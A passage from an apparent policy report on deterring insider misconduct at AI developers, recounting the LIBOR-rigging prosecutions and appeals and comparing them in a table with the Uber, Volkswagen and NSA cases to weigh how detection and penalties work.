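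Resignations like these matter for AI companies too, because an engineer can find a new job faster than a career intelligence analyst can. A rule like the one on references for British banks (section 7) would help, since it applies even if the employee resigned. But it works only if the employer finishes its investigation after the employee leaves, as the NSA's inspector general did when one employee retired partway through.

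### Traders and the rate that nobody could check

Until 2021, trillions of dollars of loans and contracts depended on LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the interest rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The administrator threw out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest.

Small changes in the submitted rates were worth a lot of money. On a panel of 16 banks, only the middle eight rates counted toward the average. A bank that raised its rate by 0.08 percentage points and stayed among the middle eight raised the average by 0.01 points, which would be worth $2.5 million on $100 billion of three-month contracts. Traders who held such contracts asked the colleagues who submitted the rates, and sometimes people at other banks, to go a little higher or lower.

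Journalists were the first to notice something wrong. In 2008 *The Wall Street Journal* published an analysis suggesting that banks were understating their borrowing costs to look healthy during the financial crisis. Regulators demanded records, and in the emails and chat messages they found a separate problem, the traders' requests. The traders had put these in writing because hardly anyone thought of them as secret.

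Regulators first fined banks over the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Barclays paid about £290 million in June 2012, and its chief executive resigned within a week. Fines around the world eventually came to roughly $9 billion.

Prosecutors then turned to individuals. In August 2015 a London jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, of conspiracy to defraud. The judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which an appeal court cut to 11. The following January, a jury acquitted six brokers accused of conspiring with him. In 2019 a jury convicted Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, over LIBOR's euro equivalent, and he was sentenced to four years.

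Both men said that a bank usually had a range of honest answers to choose from, and that picking the one that suited its trading was normal practice. The trial judges told the juries that, as a matter of law, an answer influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine. In July 2025 Britain's Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions. It held that whether the answers were genuine was a question of fact for the jury. The court thought there had been ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, who had already served five and a half years in prison.

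Some American prosecutions also failed. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the convictions of two former Rabobank traders because a key witness had read testimony that a British regulator had forced them to give. In 2022 the same court cleared two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it stated.

The Rabobank ruling matters for AI cases because a regulator will often reach the evidence before prosecutors do. If a foreign regulator compels an engineer to explain what he did to a model, and a witness reads the transcript, American prosecutors may be unable to use that witness. To avoid this, the two authorities would have to decide early who questions whom.

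Critics of the prosecutions cite Hayes as a man who went to prison for what his industry tolerated, while the executives who profited from it kept their bonuses. Prosecutors could reply that the Supreme Court never said he was innocent. The case does show that it is dangerous to write a rule after the conduct it covers. To decide whether a submitted rate was genuine, a court needs to know what submitters were allowed to consider, and nobody had clearly told them.

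Cases about hidden changes to AI systems would often have the same weakness. An engineer who makes a chatbot favour a partner company may sincerely think this is part of the job, and a jury would struggle to find otherwise unless the developer had published a rule, as section 5 suggested, or at least told its staff. An engineer who copies model weights or knowingly bypasses a review couldn't plausibly claim that this was normal practice. Hiding a change from colleagues also weakens that defence, which Hayes could make more easily because he had asked so openly.

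Britain clarified the rule in April 2013 by making it a specific crime to make a false or misleading statement in order to influence a benchmark. Regulators later made a deeper change by replacing LIBOR with rates based on actual transactions. The panels of banks that submitted estimates for the main currencies had closed by mid-2023, which removed the opportunity to skew those estimates.

Fines seem to have done little to deter traders. Currency traders at several of the banks in the LIBOR scandal kept sharing confidential information in chat rooms to manipulate a different benchmark until October 2013, well over a year after Barclays was fined. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined five banks £1.1 billion, it said they had failed to fix their controls despite its well-publicised action over LIBOR.

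### The four cases side by side

| Case | Source of detection | Route | Who was punished | Years to outcome | Evidence of later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A reporter, then new management | Publicity, regulators, prosecution | The company, its security chief, and a few dismissed staff | 4 to the final FTC order; 6 to Sullivan's conviction | Monitoring within weeks, which soon lapsed; outside assessments until 2038 |
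| Volkswagen | University researchers | Regulators, prosecution | The company, engineers and managers | About 9 to the US plea; 17 to the Braunschweig verdicts | On-road testing in Europe; Hino kept cheating until 2019 |
| NSA | Confessions, polygraphs and log reviews | Internal discipline | Five of 12 people, all lightly | Four days to seven years before discovery | Fewer known cases after 2006 |
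| Interest-rate benchmarks | Journalists, then banks' own messages | Regulators, prosecution | Banks and traders, some of whom courts later cleared | 9 to Hayes's conviction; 19 to its reversal | A new offence and a new kind of rate; currency traders carried on for a time |

The years run from the start of the misconduct, except in the NSA's row, because Ellard's letter rarely says when a punishment came.

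The last column is the weakest because comparing one firm before and after a penalty can't separate deterrence from the other changes that always accompany the penalty. Within about a year of the 2016 breach becoming public, Uber had a new chief executive's reforms, a $148 million settlement and a stricter FTC order. Even a perfect count of snooping employees could not show which of these mattered. Volkswagen's record in the United States has been clean since it stopped selling diesel cars there, but it has had no opportunity to repeat the offence.

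Recorded misuse can rise while actual misuse falls. Suppose that 40 employees a year snoop on customers and the company catches 20% of them, or eight. After a scandal, the company improves its monitoring, the number who snoop falls to 20, and it catches 60% of them, or 12. Recorded cases have risen by 50% even though misuse has halved.

The NSA figures may instead overstate improvement. Eight of the 12 cases had ended by 2006, but one search stayed hidden for seven years, so some misuse from 2008 or 2010 may not have surfaced by the time Ellard wrote his letter.

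Better evidence would require comparing many organisations, some penalised and some not, as the study of workplace-safety press releases in section 4 does. There are too few large AI developers for that. These four cases are also a skewed sample, because each became famous through a failure that went on for years. A company that quickly caught and dismissed its first snooper, and never had another, would leave no case to study.
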